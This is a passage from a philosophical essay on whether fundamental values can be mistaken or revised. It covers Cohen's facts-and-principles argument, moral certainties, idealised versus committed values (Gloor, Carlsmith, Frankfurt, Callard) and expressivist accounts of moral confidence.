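Cohen defended the second premise by challenging readers to find a counterexample. Johannsen (2016), in *Explanation and Justification*, follows the political theorist David Miller in giving a better reason. "Lying damages trust" does not by itself imply that anyone should avoid lying. A police informer who wants to break up a gang could take the same fact as a reason to lie to its members. The conclusion follows only if we add a principle about the significance of trust.

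The third premise is less secure. In *G. A. Cohen's critique of the original position*, Estlund (2016) separates two claims that are easily confused. One is that behind any principle that rests on certain facts there is a deeper principle that does not rest on those facts. The other is that there is always a principle that rests on no facts at all. The first two premises support only the weaker claim, since the deeper principle might rest on different facts, and the series might never end. Cohen thought an endless series was implausible and that few people would believe in infinitely many principles. He also limited his argument to people who clearly grasp what their principles are and why they hold them, which nobody could do if their reasons never ended. This is reasonable, but many people lack a clear grasp of why they think lying is wrong.

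In *Facts, Principles and the Third Man*, Ypi argues that Cohen has started a regress he can't stop. If a fact needs a further principle to explain why it supports a principle, then presumably that further principle needs something else to explain its support too. Johannsen replies that the fact needed a further principle only because the argument had a gap. Once Ruth adds that people should not damage trust, the conclusion follows and the gap is closed. She may still have a reason for the added principle, but Cohen's premises don't require her to have one.

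Miller raises a different difficulty, which is that "We should help people to carry out their plans" seems to presuppose the facts that people have plans and that others can help with them. Cohen answered that "we should frustrate people's plans" presupposes the same facts, so they can't be a reason for either principle. Rossi isn't satisfied, because a principle also can't settle a particular case without facts. He suggests that the same fact might be part of the support for several incompatible principles.

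Estlund distinguishes between the facts a principle rests on and the facts it operates on. The principle that people should not damage trust may rest on no facts, meaning that no fact supports it, but it operates on facts, because people have to know which acts damage trust each time they apply it. For example, it forbids lying to a friend if he would discover the lie, but not otherwise.

### Doubting a principle that rests on no facts

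Suppose Ruth traces her objection to lying back to the principle that we should help people carry out their plans, and that this principle doesn't rest on any fact. She can still wonder whether it is true. If someone asks her to imagine a man whose only plan is to drink himself to death, she may decide that her principle was too broad. A principle that is supposed to hold whatever the facts are has to give the right answer about imaginary people too, which makes it easier to attack.

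According to Mandle, Cohen denied that facts justify ultimate principles but took no position on how else people can justify them. Mandle thinks this leaves very few options, because Cohen counts every relevant truth as either a fact or a principle, so an ultimate principle has to justify itself or go without justification.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka replied in a comment on Mandle's post that Mandle had confused why something is true with how people find out that it is. Gravity explains why a ball falls, but people discovered gravity by watching things fall. In the same way, Ruth can accept that nothing deeper explains an ultimate principle and still use her judgments about particular cases as evidence for or against it. On this reading, she can use Rawls's method on ultimate principles too.

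Mandle quotes a footnote in which Cohen accepted this method for developing a moral theory but objected to adding factual beliefs to it. If Cohen meant that facts can never affect how confident someone should be in an ultimate principle, he went too far. Suppose Ruth finds that she accepts her principle in one wording and rejects it in another. This fact about her is a good reason for her to be less confident in the principle, although it has nothing to do with what would make the principle true.

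Johannsen takes a related point from Robert Jubb. Someone who believes that all evil people should be killed, and that everyone under six feet tall is evil, has a complete argument for killing everyone under six feet tall. His principle explains why he thinks height matters, but the argument gives nobody a good reason to accept its conclusion, because its premises are unjustified.

Nobody has proved that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Whether it is true does not depend on how the world happens to be, yet a mathematician can reasonably have a credence of 0.95 that it is. Ruth can be unsure about an ultimate moral principle in the same way, so a commitment can be foundational in Cohen's sense and still be provisional.

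### Ends that owe their value to other ends

A thing can also be valuable for its own sake even when its value has a further explanation. *Towards an Account of Basic Final Value* (Perrine 2023) distinguishes two kinds of "final value", its term for what this discussion calls terminal value. Something has non-basic final value if it is valuable for its own sake, but only because of its connection to other things that have final value. It has basic final value if it is valuable for its own sake regardless of any such connection.

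His example is a visit to relatives. Many people would say that the visit is good in itself. Asked why, they would mention the time they spent with particular people, and probably not the journey or the night in a hotel. That time is part of the visit, not an effect of it, so the visit has non-basic final value rather than instrumental value.

In an earlier paper, *Basic Final Value and Zimmerman's The Nature of Intrinsic Value*, Perrine explains why the distinction matters when adding up values. Suppose the visit consists of a conversation worth 10, plus a journey and a hotel stay that are each worth nothing. The conversation and journey together are also worth 10, as are the conversation and hotel stay together. Adding up the value of every part and combination of parts gives 30 for the visit, because the conversation is counted three times. Counting only basic value gives 10.

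Ruth may value both honesty and friendship for their own sake and not know which explains the other. Friendship may be good because it consists of things that are already good, like honesty and affection, or honesty may matter only because it is part of being someone's friend. She can learn something about this by imagining that she lies to a stranger on a train. The lie may be harmless if honesty matters only as part of friendship, but something of value is lost if honesty has basic value.

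Ruth could change her mind about this and still value honesty for its own sake. Philosophers argue in much the same way about which things have basic value. A hedonist thinks that only pleasure does, and he can be as unsure of that as of anything else in ethics.

### When the object of a value turns out not to exist

Suppose Ruth's brother Daniel has tried all his life to serve God, for God's sake and not for any reward, and then stops believing that God exists. Serving God looked like a terminal value, and he has lost it because of a discovery about what exists. Inquiry seems to have revised an end.

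Hume would probably have said that it wasn't. He thought reasoning could correct two errors, one of which was desiring or fearing something that does not exist, and that such feelings give way once we see the mistake. If I am afraid of a burglar downstairs and find that the noise was the cat, I stop being afraid, but my feelings about burglars don't change. Yudkowsky's model gives the same result. Daniel now assigns a probability of almost zero to every outcome in which he serves God, but the utilities of those outcomes can stay the same.

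Daniel's case is harder than the burglar's because Daniel believed that God made other things right or wrong. Suppose he thought murder was wrong because God forbids it, a view Estlund uses to illustrate the structure of Cohen's argument. On this view, "murder is wrong" rests on the principle that people should obey God's will, which holds whatever God forbids. As an atheist, Daniel can still believe this principle in the form "if there is a God, people should obey him". But it now requires nothing of him, and if it was his only reason for objecting to murder, he no longer has one.

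Presumably he will still object to murder the next morning, either because he had some other objection all along or because he has acquired a new one. It would help to know what he would have done, as a believer, if he had become convinced that God wanted him to murder someone. If he would have been horrified and refused, he probably already cared about other people independently of God. If he would sincerely have gone ahead, it is more plausible that his values have changed.

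Daniel's old values may also not settle how to live in a world without God. The model assumes that he had a utility for every outcome, including those in such a world, but a devout person may never have considered one, or may have thought it impossible. If he then comes to care about his neighbours for their own sake, he has filled a gap in his values, and whether we call this a change in them is partly a matter of definition. What he learned about God certainly changed his beliefs, but it need not have altered any terminal value. It may, however, have left him with so little to act on that he had to find new terminal values.

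### Moral certainties that nobody argues for

Daniel's objection to murder may not have rested on God or any other reason. Pleasants (2015), in *If Killing Isn't Wrong, Then Nothing Is*, argues that nobody's objection to murder rests on a reason. He starts from Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, which discusses claims such as "this is my hand". In ordinary circumstances I can't seriously doubt that this is my hand, but I don't have evidence for it either, because nothing I could offer would be more certain than the claim itself. Wittgenstein thought such certainties are not knowledge, and that people rely on them whenever they justify or question anything else.

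Pleasants thinks that some moral certainties are like this. His main example is that, barring special circumstances, it is wrong to kill an innocent person who threatens nobody. His test is to imagine someone asserting, doubting or justifying the claim in ordinary life. If a colleague remarked over lunch that it is wrong to kill people, we would wonder what was the matter with him. Philosophers do try to explain why killing is wrong, for example by saying that it deprives the victim of a valuable future, or causes "universal and irreversible disability". Pleasants has read some of these explanations to audiences, who tended to laugh. He thinks the explanations are true but absurdly out of proportion to what they are meant to explain.

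The test does not show as much as he needs. It would also be odd to announce over lunch that Paris is in France, even though anyone can look it up, because people avoid saying what everybody knows, whether or not there is evidence for it. The laughter is more interesting because it suggests that most people were already surer that killing is wrong than they could be of any theory about why.

Critics have also questioned the comparison with hands. Steffan Rummens objects that a murderer can break a moral rule he accepts, while nobody who believes that people have no wings can jump out of a window and fly. Pleasants replies that a murderer may still be certain that killing is wrong, since people often do what they know to be wrong. This seems right. Robert Brice objects that societies differ over who counts as innocent, and even over who counts as a person, so only some of them have this certainty,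 and Rummens cites Nazi Germany. Pleasants answers that every society is certain that killing is wrong but makes exceptions, often terrible ones. He points out that the Allies killed huge numbers of innocent people in Dresden and Hiroshima.

Fairhurst (2019), in *Problems in Pleasants' Wittgensteinian Idea of Basic Moral Certainties*, uses cases of euthanasia to argue that people can meaningfully doubt whether it is wrong to kill the innocent. A dying patient who begs a doctor to end her life is innocent and threatens nobody, and reasonable people are unsure what the doctor should do. Laves, in *Why Natural Moral Certainties Exist*, defends moral certainties against Fairhurst and describes them as certainties that no reasonable moral agent can doubt. Pleasants could call the patient's request a special circumstance, and so an exception. But if every serious doubt is about special circumstances,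 the only certainty left is that killing is wrong when nothing justifies it, which is nearly a tautology.

In *Certainties and the Bedrock of Moral Reasoning*, Deininger and Grimm (2024) object more generally that people can intelligibly doubt any moral claim with definite content, though others may rightly condemn them for doing so. They discuss Cora Diamond's claim that denying the injustice of slavery is nonsense, much like denying that 7 + 5 = 12. But many Americans defended slavery in the 1830s. Their arguments were vile, but we can still understand them, and sometimes we must in order to explain what was wrong with them.

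They think the only certainties beyond doubt are rules that make moral reasoning possible, such as the rule that equals should be treated equally. When a parent cuts a cake at a children's party, a child who gets a smaller slice will want to know why. The parent may say that the biggest slice is for the birthday child. Whether or not this is a good reason, it follows the rule because it points to a difference between the children. If the parent saw no need for any reason, she would no longer be justifying the slices.

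But the rule does not specify who is equal to whom. A slaveholder could accept it and claim that the people he enslaved were not his equals. It also does not settle whether Ruth should lie to her friend. People often argue sensibly about kind lies, so her honesty is not a certainty of the kind Pleasants describes. If no argument would make her give it up, that is a fact about how she holds it.

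## Values as the outcome of reflection or of commitment

Suppose there are no moral facts for Ruth to discover. She may still feel that she could be wrong to care about honesty as much as she does, and anti-realists disagree about what her mistake would be. On the idealising view, her present values are guesses at her idealised values, the ones she would hold if she had thought everything through under better conditions. On the commitment view, thinking everything through would not give her a single answer, so at some point she has to commit herself. The recent version of the commitment view grew out of difficulties with the idealising one.

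### What a person would want if she knew more

The idealising view began as an account of what is good for someone. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. He also imagines never having tasted pineapple and so not wanting it, although he would love it if he tried it. In both cases, what would benefit the person seems to depend on what they would want if they knew what they were choosing.

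A realist can agree that well-informed people tend to want good things, because they can see that those things are good. The idealising view reverses the explanation, holding that a thing is good for Ruth only because she would want it if she were well informed.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt asked which of a person's desires would survive if she repeatedly and vividly called to mind all the relevant facts, an exercise he called cognitive psychotherapy. A man who was poor as a child may crave money long after he has plenty, and the craving might fade if he kept reminding himself how little he would gain from having more.

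Peter Railton's "Moral Realism" (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk will make him feel worse. Railton asked what a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want, and answered that it would be clear fluids. He didn't ask what the informed Lonnie would want for himself, because a fully informed person is in a different situation and may need different things. Railton used this account to defend a form of realism, so anti-realists are not the only ones who use it.

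In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), David Lewis held that valuing something is wanting to want it. If Ruth wants to tell her friend a comforting lie but wishes she didn't want to, she doesn't value telling it. He held that a thing is a value if we would want to want it after imagining it as fully as anyone could. Sobel points out that this requires imagining the thing accurately but not knowing every fact.

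Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea from one person to everybody. In 2004 he proposed that a very powerful AI should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more the people they wished they were. The AI would act on these wishes only where they agreed.

All four proposals allow Ruth to be mistaken even if there are no moral facts. If she would stop caring about undetected lies after thinking about them properly, she overrates honesty now, by a standard that comes from her own reflection.

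The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who long took the idealising view as his best guess, lists eight people whose values seem open to correction in this way. One cares passionately about a cause and doesn't realise that she took it up to impress a friend. Another is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano even though he knows the money could save several lives, but he would give it away if he pictured those lives vividly. Carlsmith notices that only one of the eight cases is a straightforward mistake about means (a man is devoted to a puppy that is really an unconscious robot). In the other seven, correcting someone's values through reflection means changing what she cares about or choosing between things she cares about. Much of the idealising view's appeal may come from confusing this with correcting mistakes about means, which is easier.

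### Why anyone should defer to her better-informed self

David Enoch objected in "Why Idealize?" (2005) that people who hold the idealising view have no good reason to idealise desires. Putting a fresh battery in your watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and a fresh battery would be pointless. On the idealising view, a person's desires make things good for her. Enoch concluded that someone who insists on improving those desires first must secretly think that they track a good that doesn't depend on them.

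Sobel replies with the example of finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would have her rinse her mouth between flavours, make sure she was equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case she could still taste toothpaste with the first one. The tester takes these precautions so that the person responds to the ice cream as it really tastes, and need not have any idea which flavour ought to win. Information matters for the same reason. The woman in love wants the marriage she imagines, and information makes her desire a response to the marriage she would actually get.

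This is a good answer to Enoch, since it gives a reason to want information without assuming any independent truth about what is good. It helps less with Ruth, who already knows what the lie would do and what it would be like to tell it. She cares about both honesty and her friend's comfort, and understanding them more accurately may leave her just as torn.

Even with ice cream, it is unclear whether anyone could have all the information. In earlier work, Sobel himself doubted that a person could know what every possible life would be like for her. Some experiences change the person comparing them, so the order in which she has them matters. For example, someone who has already kissed other people can no longer find out what a particular kiss would have been like as her first.

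### Gloor's reflection procedure

We have to say how Ruth would reflect before we can say what her idealised values are. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor divides a reflection procedure into an environment, which is everything available to the person reflecting, and a strategy, which is how she uses it.

His favourite environment is a comfortable place to think, such as a mansion by a lake, with unlimited time. An AI adviser knows the schools of philosophy and tries not to push its own values. It can also run simulations, so Ruth could find out what she would value if she had been born into a poorer family or had read the same philosophers in a different order. She could talk to a simulated Kant, or let a copy of herself try out new emotions and write a report. At the end she gives the adviser a precise statement of her values, and those are her idealised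 values.

Gloor places strategies for reflection on a spectrum from conservative to open-minded. Someone with a conservative strategy starts with convictions and protects them while she reflects. Ruth, for example, might be determined to stay honest and only want to know what honesty requires. Someone with an open-minded strategy tries to learn as much as she can before favouring any view, and accepts that her values may change. People can be conservative about some questions and open-minded about others. A person at the conservative extreme has nothing left to reflect on, while a person at the open-minded extreme never finishes, because she has to start forming convictions at some point to reach an answer.

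Both the setting and the order of events could change that answer. Gloor refers to a model of deliberation in which a person grows more attached to her principles each time she reconciles them with everything she knows so far. Suppose Ruth first studies the case for truthfulness and works out a view that satisfies her. By the time she studies the case for kindness, she is already attached to that view and is harder to persuade. If she had studied kindness first, she would have been harder to persuade about truthfulness. In either order she hears every argument and responds sensibly to each, but she may end up with different values.

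The setting could also affect Ruth's thinking. She might get lonely after a few years by the lake, but if she brings friends, she will probably become more sympathetic to what they care about. Having nobody to impress might make her thinking more honest, or it might lead her to ideals she could never live by at home. Gloor observes that people often build their lives around a cause because they see terrible things happening and too few people trying to stop them. The outside world is paused while Ruth is in the mansion, so she would face no such emergencies and might treat her values more like a personal project, such as a novel she had always meant to write.

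Some procedures would go badly wrong. Ruth might start an experiment on pleasure and stay in it for centuries. She might find the place so strange that she picked some values at random to get it over with. She might meet an argument that persuades almost everybody by exploiting a quirk of the human mind. Gloor illustrates this with a sweet so delicious that people give up everything else they value to eat more of it, and believe they have learned something about morality.

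If Ruth reached different values in different but equally good runs, there would be no single set of values for her to discover. The same would be true if she ended every run undecided. Gloor calls such a person's values under-defined, meaning that nothing about her, including how she would reflect, determines a unique set of values as hers.

Under-definedness comes in degrees and is often harmless. If every run ended in the conclusion that Ruth should be honest with her friend, and the runs differed only on surprise parties, she would have most of the guidance she needs. It would matter more if half the runs ended in the conclusion that she should lie to him. Ruth would also have reason to mind if she had put off forming a view because she assumed there was already an answer to find, and would have acted differently had she known otherwise.

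### Carlsmith's three objections

Carlsmith had hoped that idealised values could give each person an authoritative standard without moral facts, but he came to doubt it. He worried that idealised values are indeterminate, that any attempt to specify them is circular, and that treating them as authoritative makes people too passive about their own values.

His examples of indeterminacy begin with a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods and no bad logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too, and asks whether his idealised self should have read it. He would call the conversion brainwashing now, but an insight once it had happened. If there were a moral truth, he could ask which judgment was closer to it. On the idealising view, he can ask only what his idealised self would think, and that depends on whether his idealised self has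 read the book.

The problem gets worse as the idealised self gets further from the actual one. A being with full information would need an enormous mind, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, for reasons he can't follow, and tells him that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it has seen something precious or lost its way, and he suspects there may be no answer.

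The circularity arises in specifying which procedure counts. If Ruth's present attitudes determine which one counts, they become the one thing about her that can't be mistaken, although she may well be confused about how to reflect. She may also be torn between several procedures, and then telling her to choose the one she endorses would be like telling a committee that can't agree on a voting system to settle the matter by a vote.

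If her idealised attitudes decide instead, we need to know how to idealise them. It isn't enough that she would endorse a procedure after going through it, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could be very grateful for the brainwashing. We might instead have ten copies of Ruth check each step of her reasoning for a thousand years, but any stopping point seems arbitrary, because a hundred copies or a million years might have revealed a mistake.

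Carlsmith illustrates passivity with a simple version of the view, on which a thing is good if you would believe it to be good given full information. Suppose you now have full information and want to know whether pleasure is good. The answer depends on whether you believe it is, but you are waiting to learn whether it is good before you form that belief. You could keep returning to the same question forever, because you have only learned to conform to a standard and nobody is left to set one.

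This third objection is the weakest as it stands. Carlsmith admits that it doesn't affect every version of the view. If goodness depends on what a fully informed person would desire, she can just notice what she desires. But Ruth already desires both to be honest and to comfort her friend, and noticing this won't settle the conflict. An idealised Ruth would have to settle it without a still more idealised Ruth to consult.

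### Whether small steps or a vote would help

An idealiser can hope that every sensible procedure would lead Ruth to much the same values if she followed it for long enough. That is an empirical claim about her, and nobody knows whether it is true. The idealiser can also accept some vagueness, just as we can accept that some people are bald without knowing exactly how few hairs a bald man has. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that hardly any idealised version of himself would end up eating as many bricks as possible or torturing cats. If so, he can be confident that both would be mistakes for him, even if his idealised selves disagree about much else.

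One reader replied to Carlsmith that we can avoid most of the trouble by taking small steps. A person moves to a slightly better situation, such as one where nobody is threatening her, instead of jumping to a mind the size of a galaxy. She trusts herself in that situation to choose the next improvement, so she approves of each step as she takes it. Carlsmith agreed that deferring to such a process would be reasonable.

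Small steps seem safer than a leap, but they can add up to a large change. If Ruth is 95% confident that each step preserves what she cares about, and the risks are independent, her confidence that twenty steps will preserve it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. It would be higher if later steps tended to correct earlier ones. Even then, she might approve of every step but be appalled if she could see the end result.

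The same reader offered small steps as a rule of thumb, not as a definition of what is good. He expected the rule to help while there were obvious problems to fix, but not once people faced the hard questions. Even an early step could change which of a person's conflicting desires is stronger. If Ruth's first improvement is to get some sleep and spend a week away from her grieving friend, his comfort may matter less to her when she returns.

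Another possibility is to let the idealised selves vote. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, considers this for Greenie, a woman who cares above all about protecting the environment. Different ways of idealising her produce a marine biologist, a banker who invests in green technology and an eco-terrorist. All three are coherent and well informed, and all grew out of values that Greenie really has. A vote among them would probably favour one of the moderate careers. Horne expects that some voting rule could be made to work, but he doubts that Greenie would care about the result. She couldn't work it out for herself, and the selves in the majority might have had incompatible reasons for their votes.

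### Choosing, and finding that one cannot choose otherwise

Horne's own solution is for Greenie to decide which of her idealised selves to trust. They all have the facts right and are coherent, so she can't use information or logic to choose between them. He thinks people already reason a little like this when they turn down a powerful job because they would dislike the person they would become.

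Carlsmith goes further and denies that Greenie has to follow any of her hypothetical selves. On his proposal, a person can be mistaken about how to get what she already values, but otherwise her hypothetical selves are advisers, and she chooses how much weight to give each one. A friend of his was upset that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend was assuming he would be stuck with Voldemort's values. If the friend would become cruel under certain conditions, that is just one more fact about him, and he can respond by rejecting that self and whatever in him would produce it.

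Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time but is no cleverer than he is. He trusts it a good deal because he can see roughly how it thinks. As he imagines it building an increasingly strange civilisation of ghosts, he trusts it less and finds it harder to say what would count as the ghosts going wrong. He thinks he would then be creating an answer rather than looking for one.

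Gloor agrees that people have to create their values to some extent. Ruth can't avoid making judgments by going to the mansion, because she would have to decide whom to take with her, what to read first and whether to let anyone alter her mind. If she can be trusted with those decisions before she has reflected, it is hard to see why she can't be trusted with some decisions about honesty. She has dealt with friends and lies all her life but has never designed a simulation of herself. Deferring to the procedure is also a commitment, since it makes her someone who trusts the procedure more than her own moral judgment.

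Gloor calls the commitments that people form in this way convictions. A conviction is a view that someone is very confident she will keep, and that matters enough to how she lives that she guards it against influences she would not endorse. He does not think people simply decide to have convictions. Someone who understands the options well may find one of them compelling, or none.

Harry Frankfurt had made this involuntary side of commitment central to his account of caring. In "The Importance of What We Care About" (1982), he discussed Martin Luther's declaration that he could do no other. Luther was physically able to walk away and knew of reasons to, but he could not bring himself to act on them. Frankfurt called this volitional necessity. An addict may also be unable to stop, but he may wish the craving would go away. Luther did not want to be able to act otherwise, and Frankfurt thought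 this made the necessity Luther's own.

In a later essay, Frankfurt described a mother who concludes, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child for adoption. When the moment comes, she finds that she can't do it. She has learned something about what she cares about that she had missed when reflecting, though she has found no flaw in her reasoning.

This example is a problem for both views. An idealiser has to explain why the mother should have kept thinking until she agreed with herself, when she had already learned what she most needed to know. Carlsmith describes a person who stands back from all her possible selves and chooses among them, but the mother never had that freedom. Similarly, it would be odd to tell Ruth that her honesty was up to her if she tried to lie to her friend that his mother had died peacefully and found that she couldn't.

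There are probably both people who find that they have an end they could not give up and people who look for one and find only several attractive possibilities. Frankfurt's account fits the first group better, and Carlsmith's fits the second. Frankfurt's cases also come closest to what a terminal value is supposed to be, since the mother's love for her child does not serve a further end or depend on the result of an argument. Even so, she may have been wrong to think she could never give up her child, because people sometimes do things they sincerely thought they could not do.

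### Whether commitment is arbitrary

Critics of the commitment view say that if reflection leaves several values equally defensible, committing to one of them is arbitrary, and nobody should base a life on an arbitrary choice. Gloor answers with an analogy to athletic fitness. Suppose someone has always wanted to be as fit as possible, then learns that there is no such thing as fitness in general, because the ideal body for a marathon differs from the ideal body for a hundred-metre sprint. She may lose interest, or she may realise that she always loved the marathon. If she trains for the marathon, she is not making a mistake, and neither is someone who trains for the sprint.

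He thinks that "doing good" resembles fitness in this respect. Thoughtful people who want to do good can understand each other perfectly and still disagree about, for example, whether it is important to create extra happy people. They are moved by something concrete, such as the thought of a child drowning in a shallow pond, and it still moves them after they learn that others would describe the goal differently.

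The comparison shows that a person can commit to one version of an ideal without thinking the others are mistaken, and without being indifferent between them. The runner chose the marathon because it appealed to her and the sprint did not. She might have loved sprinting if she had grown up elsewhere, but most friendships also depend on circumstance, and few people think less of their friends because they might have met others.

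The comparison with athletes is weaker where people's values conflict, because someone whose ideal requires her to stop what others are doing can't leave them alone the way a marathon runner can leave sprinters alone. Gloor replies that people can subordinate their own moral aims to an ethic of respect and compromise, as most voters do when they accept that the other party won. This is sensible advice for people who already care about compromise, but it gives no reason to anyone who doesn't, and on the commitment view such a person may have no other reason to compromise. Frankfurt accepted a similar result about caring when he wrote in *The Reasons of Love* (2004) that a person can be wholehearted and thoroughly wicked.

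The charge of arbitrariness is therefore weak against Ruth but stronger against a committed slaveholder, whose values we want to call wrong and not just different from ours. A defender of the commitment view can oppose him and point out any factual errors his values depend on. A separate question is whether she can also call a value mistaken when it would survive all the reflection its holder endorses.

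### The danger of closing too early

A more practical danger of commitment is that people may commit themselves before they know enough. Some of the people who defended slavery were intelligent and otherwise decent, and presumably many of them had convictions. A reader of Gloor's essay raised a similar worry. The reader was confused about basic matters such as the nature of consciousness, and hoped that better minds or better technology would one day produce new arguments. He asked how it could be safe to form moral convictions before then, and why he wouldn't change his mind if he later heard a persuasive argument against one of them. The only way he could think of to prevent this was to somehow block such arguments, which might damage the rest of his beliefs.

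Gloor replied that a conviction does not require anything like that. It is close to a prediction that one won't change one's mind, and such predictions can occasionally be wrong. Someone who keeps abandoning her convictions has been overconfident and should form fewer of them. He thinks most people should wait before deciding which kinds of minds matter morally, since so much about consciousness is still unclear. He sees less reason to wait before deciding how much of one's life to give to others, since one has to live one way or another in the meantime and future science seems unlikely to make that decision much easier.

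He also tries to say when an early conviction is reasonable. It is a good sign if someone can explain rival positions so well that their supporters would take her for one of their own. It is a bad sign if she committed herself because she thinks a rational person must have precise values, or because she concluded that without moral facts she can't be wrong about anything. Waiting can also be a mistake. A person may defer to future reflection because every choice feels slightly arbitrary, without noticing that choices might still feel that way after a thousand years of reflection. If she never practises forming a view, she will keep thinking she isn't ready to.

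Gloor's reply makes early commitment look much less dangerous by making convictions less final. If someone merely predicts that she will keep a view, and would give it up for a good enough reason, the view is still provisional, much like the judgments that Rawls said we never expect to withdraw. The mother in Frankfurt's example is different, because a better argument for adoption might not change what she is able to do. The reader's worry therefore applies fully only to people who would keep a value whatever the argument, since they can't answer, as Gloor does, that they will change their minds if they turn out to be wrong.

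### Acting on a value one does not yet hold

So far Ruth has either had a value or lacked it. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who are still acquiring one. One of her examples is a student who takes a class in classical music because she wants to learn to appreciate it. She can't yet hear what is good about the music, so she can't be going for its sake as a music lover would. But she isn't going only for the marks either, because she would have reason to be disappointed if she got an A and still found the symphonies dull.

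Callard says the student acts on "proleptic" reasons, which anticipate a value she doesn't fully grasp. She may get through a long concert by promising herself chocolate or thinking of a teacher she admires. She knows these are not the best reasons for listening to music and hopes better ones will replace them. Callard contrasts her with an ambitious person, who already understands the success he is after and just has to obtain it.

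Ruth is a hypothetical twenty-year-old who tells easy lies and admires her aunt, who never lies. She begins telling people the truth, at first mainly so that her aunt will think well of her, though she also vaguely senses that her aunt's friendships have something her own lack. After some years she no longer needs her aunt's approval, and she can say what she had been missing. At twenty, she does not treat honesty as a working assumption, because she is trying to come to care about it and not just to act honestly for now. Nor is honesty a settled end for her, since she can hardly say what is good about it.

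Callard uses such cases to answer an old puzzle about self-creation. If Ruth's new values follow from her old ones, she has not created anything, and if they don't, it seems to be an accident that she ended up with them. Callard answers that the younger Ruth brings the older one into existence, but the older Ruth's understanding of honesty explains what the younger one was trying to do. Carlsmith says he lacks an account of how a choice can create a value without being a mere whim, and Callard's answer gives him one. Ruth created her new values over several years, through many small choices and with frequent doubts about whether she was getting it right.

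It also raises the problem of the egoist novel again. A young man who admires a charming egoist could set out to become like him, use his friends' approval to overcome his scruples, and at thirty think of his younger self as a sentimental boy who didn't understand. His progress would feel to him the way Ruth's feels to her. Callard describes aspirants as learning to see value that is really there. A realist can say that Ruth learned to see such value and the young man did not, but an anti-realist needs another way to distinguish the two cases.

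According to Sarah Buss, every personal ideal, however specific, implicitly includes the ideal of being responsive to reasons. If that is right, then Ruth was also trying to understand why honesty was worth caring about, and she would have fallen short of her own ideal if she had stopped listening to people who thought it wasn't. The egoist has the same obligation to himself. If he has to avoid his old friends to stay convinced, he has a reason to doubt what he learned, and he can recognize that reason without appealing to moral facts. But he may listen to them patiently and remain an egoist.

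## Whether someone can think a fundamental value of their own is mistaken

The egoist may still be an egoist after forty years of listening to his friends, and they can still say that he is wrong. It is less clear that he could think so himself if nothing he regards as better thinking would ever change his view. The same question arises about Ruth and honesty. If she can suspect that a value is mistaken even though it would survive all her reflection, then having a value is a lot like having a belief. If she can't, her moral uncertainty doesn't extend to the values that would survive all her reflection.

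Most of the debate is about expressivism, because an expressivist has to explain what moral doubt is before anyone can ask whether it can extend to fundamental values. A realist can simply say that Ruth is mistaken if the moral facts are different from what she thinks.

### Certitude, robustness and importance

*Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (Smith 2009, first published in 2002) starts from the fact that moral judgments vary in certitude, robustness, and importance. Certitude is how confident someone is in the judgment. Robustness is how well that confidence would hold up against new information and further thought. Importance is how much the matter counts if the judgment is right. Certitude and importance can differ, since Ruth might be quite certain that a lie is only slightly wrong.

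When people call a moral view provisional, they may mean that it has low certitude (the person is unsure of it) or low robustness (new arguments would easily change it). Suppose Ruth has a credence of 0.6 that lying is wrong in itself. She has read both sides for twenty years and expects her credence to stay at about 0.6 for the rest of her life. Her fifteen-year-old nephew has a credence of 0.99, but he has never heard an argument against his view, and one good philosophy lesson would lower his credence to 0.5. His belief is provisional despite his confidence, though he probably wouldn't call it that. Ruth's is provisional too if a good enough new argument would change her mind, even though she doesn't expect to meet one.

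Smith challenged expressivists by arguing that a desire has too few dimensions to account for certitude, importance and robustness. A desire varies only in its strength and in how stable that strength is over time. Stability can represent robustness, but then strength has to represent both certitude and importance. If Ruth's disapproval of a lie is weak, we can't tell whether she is unsure that it is wrong or sure that it is only slightly wrong. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, in *Metaethical Implications*, point out that people who take moral judgments to be beliefs avoid this problem, because they can treat certitude as a degree of belief and importance as part of what the person believes.

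Smith also considered David Lewis's view that valuing something is wanting to want it. On this view, Ruth's valuing of honesty has two strengths, how much she wants to have the desire and how strong she wants it to be, and one could represent certitude and the other importance. Lenman (2003) explains in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement* why Smith rejected this. Nothing determines which strength should represent certitude and which importance. The proposal also gets motivation wrong, because a desire that Ruth would merely like to have does not motivate her. Whichever feature we matched with the desire she actually has would always outweigh the other. But in real life, a faint suspicion that something is terrible sometimes, but not always, outweighs near certainty about something minor.

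### Expressivist accounts of moral confidence

Lenman answered Smith by treating moral judgments as partly made up of beliefs, and Ridge (2003) did the same in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*. On this approach, Ruth's judgment that lying is wrong has two parts. She wants to act as an improved version of herself would advise, and she believes that this improved Ruth would advise her not to lie. Her certitude is her confidence in that belief, and the importance of the matter is how strongly she thinks the improved Ruth would feel about it. Lenman is quite sure that his improved self would like him to give up smoking, but he has no idea whether it would think he should be married by now.

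The improved Ruth resembles the idealised selves of the idealising view, but here she helps to describe what Ruth is doing when she judges that lying is wrong, and does not make that judgment true. Ridge adds that the meaning of moral words does not settle what counts as an improvement. His example is the Muggletonians, a religious sect that held that reason and knowledge were harmful. A Muggletonian would have regarded a fully informed version of himself as something like Satan, yet he understood words like "good" as well as anyone.

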